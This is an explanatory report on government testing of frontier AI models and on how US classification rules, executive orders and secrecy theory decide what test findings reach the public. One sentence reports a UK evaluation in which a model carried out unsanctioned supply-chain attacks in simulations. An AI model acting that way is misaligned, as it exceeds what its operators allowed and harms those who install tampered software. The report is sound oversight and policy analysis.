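# Public trust in government disclosure of classified findings about AI

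## What governments learn about AI risks and who else can see it

Governments now test the most capable AI models, in many cases before the companies that build them release them. The testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They do part of this work in classified settings, where only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see the results. Citizens therefore rely on officials to tell them about dangers that could affect them. In the United States and Britain, whether the public learns that an agency has found a model dangerous depends on voluntary agreements with companies, secrecy rules, the choices of a few officials and the persistence of the people who check those officials' work.

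### What the agencies test for, and who does it

Most of the testing examines whether people could misuse a model to do damage they otherwise couldn't. The fullest published results are on computer attacks. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, try to take it over. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with access to the network but no login and had to gain administrator control of its research section. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)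 reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and that a model solved it the first time it was used.

For chemical and biological weapons, testers measure "uplift", the help that a model gives beyond what the user already knows. In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI systems, released a chemistry benchmark (a standardised test) developed with the US government. Its 600 questions cover cases in which the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that when Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, they were right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds of the time. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually still answered it. Uplift is also a concern for nuclear misuse,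 but it is harder to test because much of the knowledge needed to judge an answer is classified.

Loss of control, in which a model takes actions its operators did not sanction, is a separate danger because it can happen without a malicious user. In September 2026, UK AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people then install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

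The civilian tester of AI models in the United States is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* describes the order's effects at NASA.

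CAISI evaluates AI models before their release under agreements with the companies that develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. That month, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on the national security risks of AI. But no company or other federal office has a legal duty to heed CAISI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026.

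Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, a formal role in assessing AI models. The order set up a classified benchmark for cyber capability and a voluntary review before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's Director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to it before they release it to a first group of trusted partners. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

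UK AISI was also founded in 2023. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology. It also gets access to models before launch. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's public adviser on computer security, which helped review the design of Zero Energy. Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers of its own.

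### Why outsiders cannot repeat the tests

Scientists usually believe a result because someone else has repeated the experiment. Outsiders can seldom repeat government tests of frontier models, partly because they do not have the models. Some of the models CAISI had tested by May 2026 were still unreleased, so only the government and the company could have checked those results.

Companies release their models with safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, but they often give the agency a copy with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's "unmitigated capabilities", in the words of Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. A researcher who asks the public version a question the testers asked and gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model could have answered without the safeguards.

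Outsiders cannot see the test material either. Models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely, so the makers of a good test keep its questions private. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave FedScoop this reason for withholding the chemistry benchmark's data. Classification also legally bars disclosure of the NSA's benchmark. One argument for classifying it is that an attacker could use a list of the tasks that distinguish a dangerous model to learn what to look for.

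Private testers somewhat narrow the gap between what governments know and what the public can see. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in the company's own suite, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63% of the easy ones, against 14%. This agrees with the British result, and agreement between two separate suites is stronger evidence than either result alone. Citizens still have to rely on the testers' reports for both.

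### The path of a finding

A finding can stop at any of five steps on its way to the public: the test, the classification marking, the decision on release, scrutiny by outsiders or cleared overseers, and the judgement of citizens.

A company under a voluntary agreement can withhold a model from testing, and the testing agency can run short of time or fail to draw out what the model can do. UK AISI wanted people to read its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Tests can also make a model look stronger than it is. A misconfigured router in the simulated network gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended, and outsiders know this only because the institute published it. Flaws are less likely to be found in tests that outsiders cannot see. Mingyan Liu made this objection to the American arrangement in her article for the Federation of American Scientists,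 arguing that the official who writes the standard also applies it and no outside expert can catch an error.

An official with the power to classify information decides whether disclosing a finding would damage national security, and if so marks it as classified. That decision binds everyone who handles the document afterwards. It may be justified, since a full account of how a model broke into a well-defended network could serve as instructions. The finding may also be overclassified, meaning that its release would not damage national security. An outsider who sees only the marking cannot tell whether the classification is justified.

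Even when a result is unclassified, an agency's leaders or the politicians above them can decline to publish it. The Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer. That December, by contrast, UK AISI published the Zero Energy result with its caveats, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC told organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there and to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* noted that Haigh conceded none of this advice was new, though the finding made it more urgent.

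Journalists, researchers and people who file requests under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) scrutinize agencies from outside, using whatever information they can obtain. FOIA gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. These outsiders have trouble when they do not know what to ask for, as the freedom-of-information blog Unredacted (2010) noted about records whose existence nobody suspects. Congressional committees and courts also provide outside scrutiny and can act as secrecy surrogates, meaning that they may see secrets and the public expects them to check the government on its behalf. Surrogates may lack the technical knowledge or the will to press an agency, and a committee that learns the truth may have no right to disclose it.

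When an agency publishes nothing about a new AI model, citizens cannot tell whether it ran no test, ran one and found nothing alarming, or found something and kept it secret. If the agency does issue a statement, citizens have to decide whether to believe it without being able to repeat its work.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) considers how to decide whom to believe without proof. Her argument depends on distinguishing reliance, trust and trustworthiness. People rely on someone when they act on the expectation that the other party will do their part, often because they have no alternative. They trust someone when they rely on them in the belief that they deserve it. Trustworthiness is a quality of the other party, whatever anyone believes about them. O'Neill holds in the British Academy's *Trust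 Trustworthiness Transparency* that judging it requires judging honesty, competence and reliability. Philosophers still dispute how trust relates to reliance (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*), but these working definitions are enough to follow her argument.

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill concludes that the proper aim is to trust the trustworthy and no one else, and that governments and pollsters are wrong to seek more trust. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she told her audience, giving the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings. By this standard, a poll showing rising confidence in government AI tests would be good news only if the tests deserved it.

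Tap water is one of her examples. Nearly everybody drinks it, including people who tell pollsters they do not trust the water company. Someone who seriously mistrusted it could boil the water, filter it or buy bottles, so a household that does none of these things probably trusts the supply more than it admits. A family that cannot afford the alternatives has to rely on the company and may not trust it. Neither household's opinion affects whether the water is clean. Both have grounds for a judgement if they can look up an independent laboratory's results and question the people who took the samples.

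Like the family without alternatives, a patient whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted attack on its network never chose to rely on the NSA's benchmark. O'Neill observes that nobody can opt out of public harms, and that people's behaviour is poor evidence of trust or mistrust when they have no choice.

Part of O'Neill's argument favours a secretive agency. She holds that deception, not secrecy, is the real enemy of trust, and that a flood of unsorted information can leave people more confused. But she also holds that well-placed trust requires people to be able to trace a particular claim to a particular source and check it in some way, which the public cannot do with a classified result. A March 2026 post on the Blog of the APA, the American Philosophical Association's site, argued that people in a democracy cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they are doing and why. O'Neill's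 remedy is for institutions to account for themselves to people with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it". Cleared committees could assess secret evidence, but reporting on it is much harder.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Secrets also differ in depth. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow when members of the public know that officials are withholding a particular piece of information, and deep when a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. Most state secrets fall between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. He took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied it to private disputes such as those over contracts.

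The kind of case Scheppele describes is familiar from office life. An employee who learns that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance can ask what was said, complain or start looking for another job. If she never hears about the meeting, she cannot respond to it, however alert she is. A deep secret can be harmless, like a surprise birthday party, but if it is harmful, the person it is kept from cannot defend herself.

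Pozen concludes that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones, because citizens cannot challenge what they do not suspect. The American tests involve both kinds, or at least could. The public knows that CAISI has tested unreleased models, so the results are a shallow secret. A reporter can ask which models were tested, and a senator can demand an answer. An alarming result from a model whose existence the company has never announced would be close to a deep secret. Shallow secrets can also be objectionable, and the law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon has drawn attention to those that conceal illegal or potentially illegal conduct by the government.

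### Public rules for keeping secrets

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) considers when a democracy may keep secrets. He argues that concern for accountability can support secrecy as well as openness, since citizens may want policies that would fail if the details came out. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* sets out his two conditions. The secrecy must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Officials may withhold the content, but the fact that they are withholding it and the rules for doing so must be open to public debate.

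Unmarked police cars show how voters can control a secret without knowing its details. The police do not reveal which cars are theirs, because that would defeat the purpose. But anyone can know that such cars exist, what law permits them and how officers must identify themselves. Drivers can contest tickets in court, and a town that dislikes the practice can elect people who will end it.

This asks for more than Immanuel Kant's publicity test, which condemns a policy if its principle could not survive being made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's test is hypothetical and might leave room for actual secrecy, whereas Thompson wants the rules to be public in fact. Lawyers have made similar demands. *Secret Law* (2018), an article on legal rules that the government keeps from the public, proposes reforms that include having no secrets about the scope of secret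 law. The condition of necessity is more contested. Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that an appeal to necessity does not by itself make secrecy politically legitimate, and officials themselves decide what is necessary.

The American review partly meets Thompson's publicity condition. Executive Order 14409 is public, so anyone can find out that a classified threshold exists and who sets it. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August 2026 the White House finalised the framework containing the terms of the review without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would begin to use it. Thompson's condition could allow a secret threshold, but not unpublished terms of review. The rules for classifying information are public, so the question there is how officials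 apply them to AI test results.

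## How a test result becomes secret

American officials classify AI test results under the same rules they use for war plans and intelligence reports. The rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The National Security Council's staff started work on an overhaul in 2022, but the order was still in force in August 2026, when the head of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the secrecy watchdog at the National Archives, cited it as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). A president can rewrite the system by signing a new order, because Congress has left almost all of it to the executive. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, as Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification.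 Here's Where to Start*.

### The decision to classify

Few officials can make something secret that was not secret before. The President and Vice President have this power, as do agency heads and other officials the President designates. They can delegate it in writing to others. The order's term for all of these officials is "original classification authorities."

An official with the authority to classify information may do so only if the US government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. This condition matters for AI because companies also test their own models. If a company finds that its model can hack into power stations, officials cannot classify the finding unless it comes under government control. If the NSA discovers the same thing, the government has produced the information and can classify it.

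The information must also concern one of eight subjects. AI results could fit several of them, including "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", infrastructure vulnerabilities, the development of weapons of mass destruction, and intelligence methods. Officials may not classify basic research not clearly related to national security.

Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably lead to damage that he or she can identify or describe. The level depends on how bad the damage would be:

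| Level | Harm that disclosure could reasonably cause |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

The order does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave" damage, so two careful officials could give the same AI result different levels. Officials must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which one applies, and must not classify the result at all if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The rule on doubt does not give anyone a right to go to court. Officials also do not have to describe the damage in writing, because the document needs only a concise reason, which can be a citation of one of the eight subjects.

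A tester who finds something alarming but has no power to classify it must protect the result as if it were classified and send it to an agency with the right expertise and authority, which has 30 days to decide whether it should be secret. The White House settled part of this question in advance for the American cyber tests when its June 2026 order on AI called for a "classified benchmarking process", as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

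Officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency that cleared a model and then discovered that its test had been faulty could not lawfully classify the information to conceal the mistake or to protect an AI company's reputation. The ban's weakness is that it depends on the official's motive. A report on a faulty test may contain details that would help an attacker, and an official who wants to hide the mistake can truthfully cite those details as grounds for classification.

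### How a marking spreads

Most classified documents get their markings from other documents. Anyone with a clearance who summarises or extracts classified information must carry its marking into the new text, even if they have no power to classify information originally. Suppose the NSA classifies its threshold for dangerous models as Secret. A Treasury analyst who mentions the threshold in a briefing note must mark that passage Secret, and so must a colleague who later paraphrases it. If the note draws on several classified sources, it stays classified for the longest period that applies to any of them.

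In 2017, the last year for which ISOO published such counts, it reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, meaning copied markings. That is roughly 840 derivative decisions for every original one, so an error in an original decision can be copied many times.

Staff are supposed to avoid errors by consulting classification guides, which list the types of information an agency protects and the level for each. In ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors found deficiencies in eight of nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Two did not give the level for each item, and three lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but ISOO did not say which department's guides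 had which faults, or whether any guide covered AI.

The rules require authors to show which portions of a report are classified and which are not. If only a small portion is classified, authors should put it in a separate annex whenever feasible. A report on an AI model could therefore have a public main text and a secret appendix.

### How secrecy ends

The official who classifies a document must set a date or an event for its release. Without an earlier date, the default is ten years, which an official can extend to 25. Agencies must release historically valuable records at the end of their twenty-fifth year unless an exemption applies. An AI test report from 2026 would stay secret until 2036 by default, and could stay secret until the end of 2051 under the 25-year limit. These are long periods for a technology in which a model can be obsolete within a year. The official could choose an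 event rather than a date, such as the repair of the software flaws that the test used.

Information is supposed to lose its classification as soon as it no longer meets the standard. The original classifier, that person's successor or a supervisor can declassify it. In exceptional cases, a senior official may declassify information that still meets the standard if the public interest outweighs the damage. When first classifying information, officials consider only the harm disclosure would do, not what citizens would gain. A leak does not declassify a document, so officials may have to keep protecting a result that newspapers have already printed.

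A member of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document for release if the request describes it well enough for staff to find it. The papers of the sitting president's White House staff are exempt. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main security departments and the National Archives. ISOO reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, over half of them because agencies had missed their own deadlines. An appeal is therefore unlikely to help someone who wants to know about a model on sale this year.

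A document can stay secret for years even when the people who wrote it want it published. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) called for the release of a 7,000-word summary of intelligence that presidents received before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks had wanted the summary published.

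Political leaders can move much faster. In July 2026 President Trump said his acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A former official warned that careless releases could expose hacking tools, harm relations with other countries and get people killed. Under the order, the director can declassify intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the agency that produced the information. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so a director could use this power to publish an alarming AI result. The director could also publish one reassuring result and keep the rest secret, and readers would have no way to notice.

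### Secrecy without a stamp

Restricted Data is the category for nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official decision, and lawyers call it "born secret". If a chatbot worked out a weapon design on its own, its answer could in principle be Restricted Data immediately. American courts have never settled how far the government can enforce this rule against private people who reach such knowledge by themselves.

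Agencies also restrict much unclassified material. Controlled unclassified information is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard or share only within limits. Agencies can apply the label without identifying damage to national security. ISOO found that only about half of federal agencies had finished and implemented their policies for handling it by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to let the defence secretary withhold such information from release under public-access laws, as CBS News reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so that power might cover the NSA's unclassified work on AI.

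Test results can also contain company secrets. A developer that lends an agency an unreleased model will want testers to promise to keep its technical details confidential, and federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without permission commit a crime. Some parts of a test are easier to claim as trade secrets than others. For example, a developer can plausibly call the design of its safety filter a trade secret, but it is harder to make that claim about the filter's failure.

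Finally, an agency can write an unclassified report and not publish it, as CAISI had to do with its model assessments in June 2026. Such a report has no release date, no stated reason for secrecy and no named classifier, and the appeals panel has no classification decision to review. For a Top Secret report, by contrast, the rules require someone to say when its secrecy should end. The public can still request the unclassified report under FOIA.

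### The case for secrecy

A good cyber test consists of tasks that weak models fail and dangerous models pass. Someone planning an attack could run the tasks on every model they can access and choose the one that scores highest. A hostile developer could train a model on them. Some tests may also use flaws in software that hospitals and power companies still run, or copy the layout of a real network. In chemistry and nuclear physics, the marking scheme is more dangerous than the questions because it contains the right answers.

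Publishing a test's threshold would let a developer train a model to fail a few of the tasks and score just below the threshold, with most of its ability intact. Foreign intelligence services would also learn which skills the NSA considers advanced, and could guess from this which attacks it expects to stop.

Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals a new connection that itself meets the standard for secrecy. For example, one document may name a model, another may give the date of a test, and a third may mention that an electricity company received an urgent warning the following week. Together, these documents suggest what the model did in the test.

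If officials wrongly withhold a result, they can still publish it a month later, but nobody can recall a working attack from the internet. Leaks could also lead developers, who take part in American testing voluntarily, to stop lending their models. If UK AISI shared a result in confidence, the rules would require American officials to presume that its unauthorised disclosure would damage national security.

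These arguments are very strong for test questions, answers and attack methods, but much weaker for conclusions. UK AISI's Zero Energy results gave British organisations a useful warning. Attackers also learned which model to seek out, but they could have found that out by trying the models. The threshold-gaming argument also weakens when an agency replaces its test, which it must do often if models keep mastering the old ones.

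### Sharing part of a nuclear secret

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has let Anthropic use some of its knowledge without making that knowledge public. NNSA specialists know what a person trying to build a bomb would need to ask. AI companies mostly do not know this, and much of the information that would teach them is Restricted Data. After testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks, the NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about reactors, medicine or arms control. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

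Anthropic announced the result in August 2025. In preliminary tests, the classifier sorted nuclear conversations into concerning and benign with 96% accuracy. The test conversations were artificial, and the classifier caught about 95% of those about weapons with no false alarms. It did less well on real conversations, where it flagged some harmless discussions of news from the Middle East. This is a common problem in detecting rare events, because when almost nobody is asking how to build a bomb, even a tiny rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than true ones.

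The NNSA gave Anthropic's engineers the indicators, but the weapons knowledge behind them stayed with the government. The public learned that the classifier existed, roughly how it worked and how it scored. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the list of indicators leaves out something important, and the accuracy figure comes from the company that built the tool. But the NNSA showed that a secret finding can protect people who never see it, which an agency cannot do if it shares none of the finding.

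### Why officials classify too much

People who have worked with secrets generally agree that the government classifies too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the 11 September attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee, when pressed, that about half of classified information was overclassified. Both figures are impressions that did not come from a random sample or a fixed standard. Kean was also reading about a past event, so some of the original reasons for secrecy may have lapsed.

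There are no better figures on overclassification. ISOO's inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they examined in fiscal year 2024, but this is not a rate of overclassification, because the most common error, a missing list of sources, can occur in a correctly classified document. The 2017 counts show how many classification decisions agencies reported, not how many were correct. ISOO has published no government-wide count since then because the agencies' data were so poor, according to Harper at the Knight First Amendment Institute.

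The evidence that a problem exists is firmer, because officials also complain of it. ISOO's director told the President in 2025 that overclassification was a longstanding problem that eroded public trust and endangered national security. A Pentagon memo of 5 October 2026 blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An earlier Air Force notice had cited frequent overclassification. The Pentagon generally has little reason to exaggerate its own failings, but here it was arguing for a new AI tool to help classify documents. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that such a tool could also produce mistakes faster, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days*.

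The Obama administration's order sets the same range of sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal, for officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently release properly classified information and for those who classify information in breach of the rules. In practice, officials risk much more by releasing information than by withholding it. Prosecutors can charge a leaker with a crime, but there is no comparable offence of keeping too much secret. A harmful release also has a visible victim and an identifiable culprit. When an official withholds something harmless, the people who would have used it do not know what they have missed, so nobody complains.

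A tester who has to mark a report on a model's hacking ability by the end of the day has reasons to mark all of it Secret. Doing so is less work than going through the text line by line, and she will probably never hear about it again. If she instead marks one paragraph too low and an attacker uses it, investigators will ask who marked it. The order encourages colleagues with access to challenge a marking they think is wrong and forbids retaliation against them, but a challenge still uses up their time and goodwill, and the benefits go to strangers.

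The same pressures are stronger for AI. The field is new, so the officials who classify findings have little experience of which disclosures do harm. A cautious official can always imagine a future model that would make today's details more useful to an attacker.

### An invented report, part by part

In a hypothetical case, a government team tests an unreleased model called Larch on 40 hacking tasks in the simulated network of an electricity company. Officials designate Larch as dangerous and ask its developer to delay the release. Under the rules, authors mark each portion of a document separately, so it is useful to ask what harm each portion would do if it became public.

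| Part | Content in the invented report | Harm from release | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 40 tasks, six of which use real software flaws that nobody has fixed | High for the six, since attackers could use them at once | Classify the six until vendors repair the flaws |
| Method | Larch had network access, no password, 20 hours per attempt and its safeguards switched off | Low for the outline; higher for the instructions that drew out its best work | Publish the outline and withhold the instructions |
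| Threshold | A model that completes enough tasks counts as dangerous | Developers could aim just below it | Classify until the agency replaces the test |
| Score | 27 of 40 tasks | Low if it stands alone | Publish it, or a range |
| Safeguards | The public version refuses nine harmful requests in ten, but one trick defeats it | High for the trick, low for the refusal rate | Publish the rate now, and the trick after a repair |
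| Decision | A delay of three weeks while electricity companies prepare | Low, apart from a hint to attackers that the model is worth having | Publish |
| Dissent | Two testers think that 20 hours was too short | Low, unless they describe the tasks | Publish without the task details |

It is less clear whether the other 34 tasks qualify for classification. The team would want to keep them private so that models cannot learn the answers, but a spoiled test is not in itself damage to national security. An official could argue that it causes such damage by leaving the government unable to spot the next dangerous model. That argument is reasonable, but it would justify classifying almost any exam the government sets.

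Scores and decisions that are harmless on their own can together reveal the threshold. If a second model completes 24 tasks and officials do not designate it, anyone who knows both models' scores and decisions can work out that the threshold is 25, 26 or 27. If the agency publishes every score and decision, it will soon reveal the threshold. It could instead publish scores in broad ranges, or publish the decisions and withhold the scores until it retires the test. Either way, an electricity company would still learn that Larch is dangerous.

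Officials would be most tempted to hide the dissent. If the two testers are right, Larch is more capable than its score suggests, and an official might not want people to know that the agency ended the test too early. Embarrassment is not a valid reason to classify their opinion, but the agency can leave it unpublished as part of an internal discussion without classifying it.

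## The American review of frontier models in 2026

Until the spring of 2026, the American government published some of its test results, though few concerned American models. Over the following months, White House officials took control of what the testers could publish and set up a review whose rules only the participating companies have seen.

### What CAISI had published

In late 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, worked with UK AISI to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Both reports were published. NIST also lists draft guidance to help developers limit risks, and later papers on the statistics of model tests and on monitoring AI systems after release.

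Under its new name, CAISI, the office turned to evaluating Chinese models. In 2025 it compared several DeepSeek models with American ones and found that the DeepSeek models were behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned that their censorship could pose risks to users. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. On 1 May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

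The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so CAISI needed nobody's permission to test them or publish its findings. American companies gave CAISI access to their closed models under agreements. The 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That may be enough to explain why the reports covered only Chinese models. The choice also suited an administration that wanted to show American companies in the lead. The public had seen the results of only a few of CAISI's evaluations.

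### An announcement that disappeared

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced CAISI's three new testing agreements and described the office as industry's primary point of contact in the government. By the afternoon of 11 May the page had been replaced by an error message, and the link later led to CAISI's general site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). NIST had already emailed the text to its subscribers, so the deletion did not keep it secret.

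A month later, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered CAISI to take the announcement down while the officials finished an executive order on AI. The story is also available in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

CAISI lacked stable leadership at the time. In April, days after Collin Burns became its director, the White House asked him to resign. Officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over and left in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, but a Commerce official told reporters that everyone had understood the appointment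 to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a senior Commerce official's claim that in about April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal policy on computer security. If the claim is right, the White House may have been helping to run CAISI before the order that brought in the NSA.

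### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3, on frontier models, gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a test and a voluntary arrangement with developers. These were the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, the latter through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI.

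Clause (a) requires the classified benchmark and the threshold for covered frontier models. Both concern only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

The clause gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. They can advise the Director but have no vote. Read strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, took it to cover deciding whether each model meets the threshold as well. The AI policy researcher Merve Hickok read it the same way in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). Their reading is plausible because the order gives the decision on each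 model to no other official, but clause (b) refers only to companies working with "the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies.

Clause (a) also directs the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase the order does not define. Officials could comply by giving a company its score, briefing a group of vetted academics or sending nothing at all. Hickok points out that engineers without a security clearance may be unable to see the results for a model they built. The clause does not name Congress or the public as recipients, though it does not forbid an unclassified summary.

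Under clause (b), the voluntary framework should let developers ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. It should also let them give the government early access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports have often described this as 30 days before public release, which is a different date. If a company planned to release a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September, three months before the public release. The clause sets only a maximum, so a single day of access would also satisfy it.

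The access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Like the rules on trade secrets, these could give officials a reason to withhold unclassified test results.

Finally, clause (b) lets developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the stated aims of secure innovation and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. A power company that gets a model a few weeks before attackers do can use it to find and repair its own flaws, and a software company with the same early access also gets a head start on its competitors. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and does not require anyone to publish the list. Hickok objects that an intelligence agency will help decide who gets this privilege.

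Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance before a model's release. The clause applies only to this section, so it does not affect other powers over AI companies, such as export controls. Under section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the government. A company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order, nor could a citizen who wanted the results.

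The Congressional Research Service identified gaps that would remain even if the agencies fully carried out the order. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of the order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for the software flaws that AI models can now find in large numbers. The Treasury was to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which to repair first. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Commerce was among the participants but CAISI was not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

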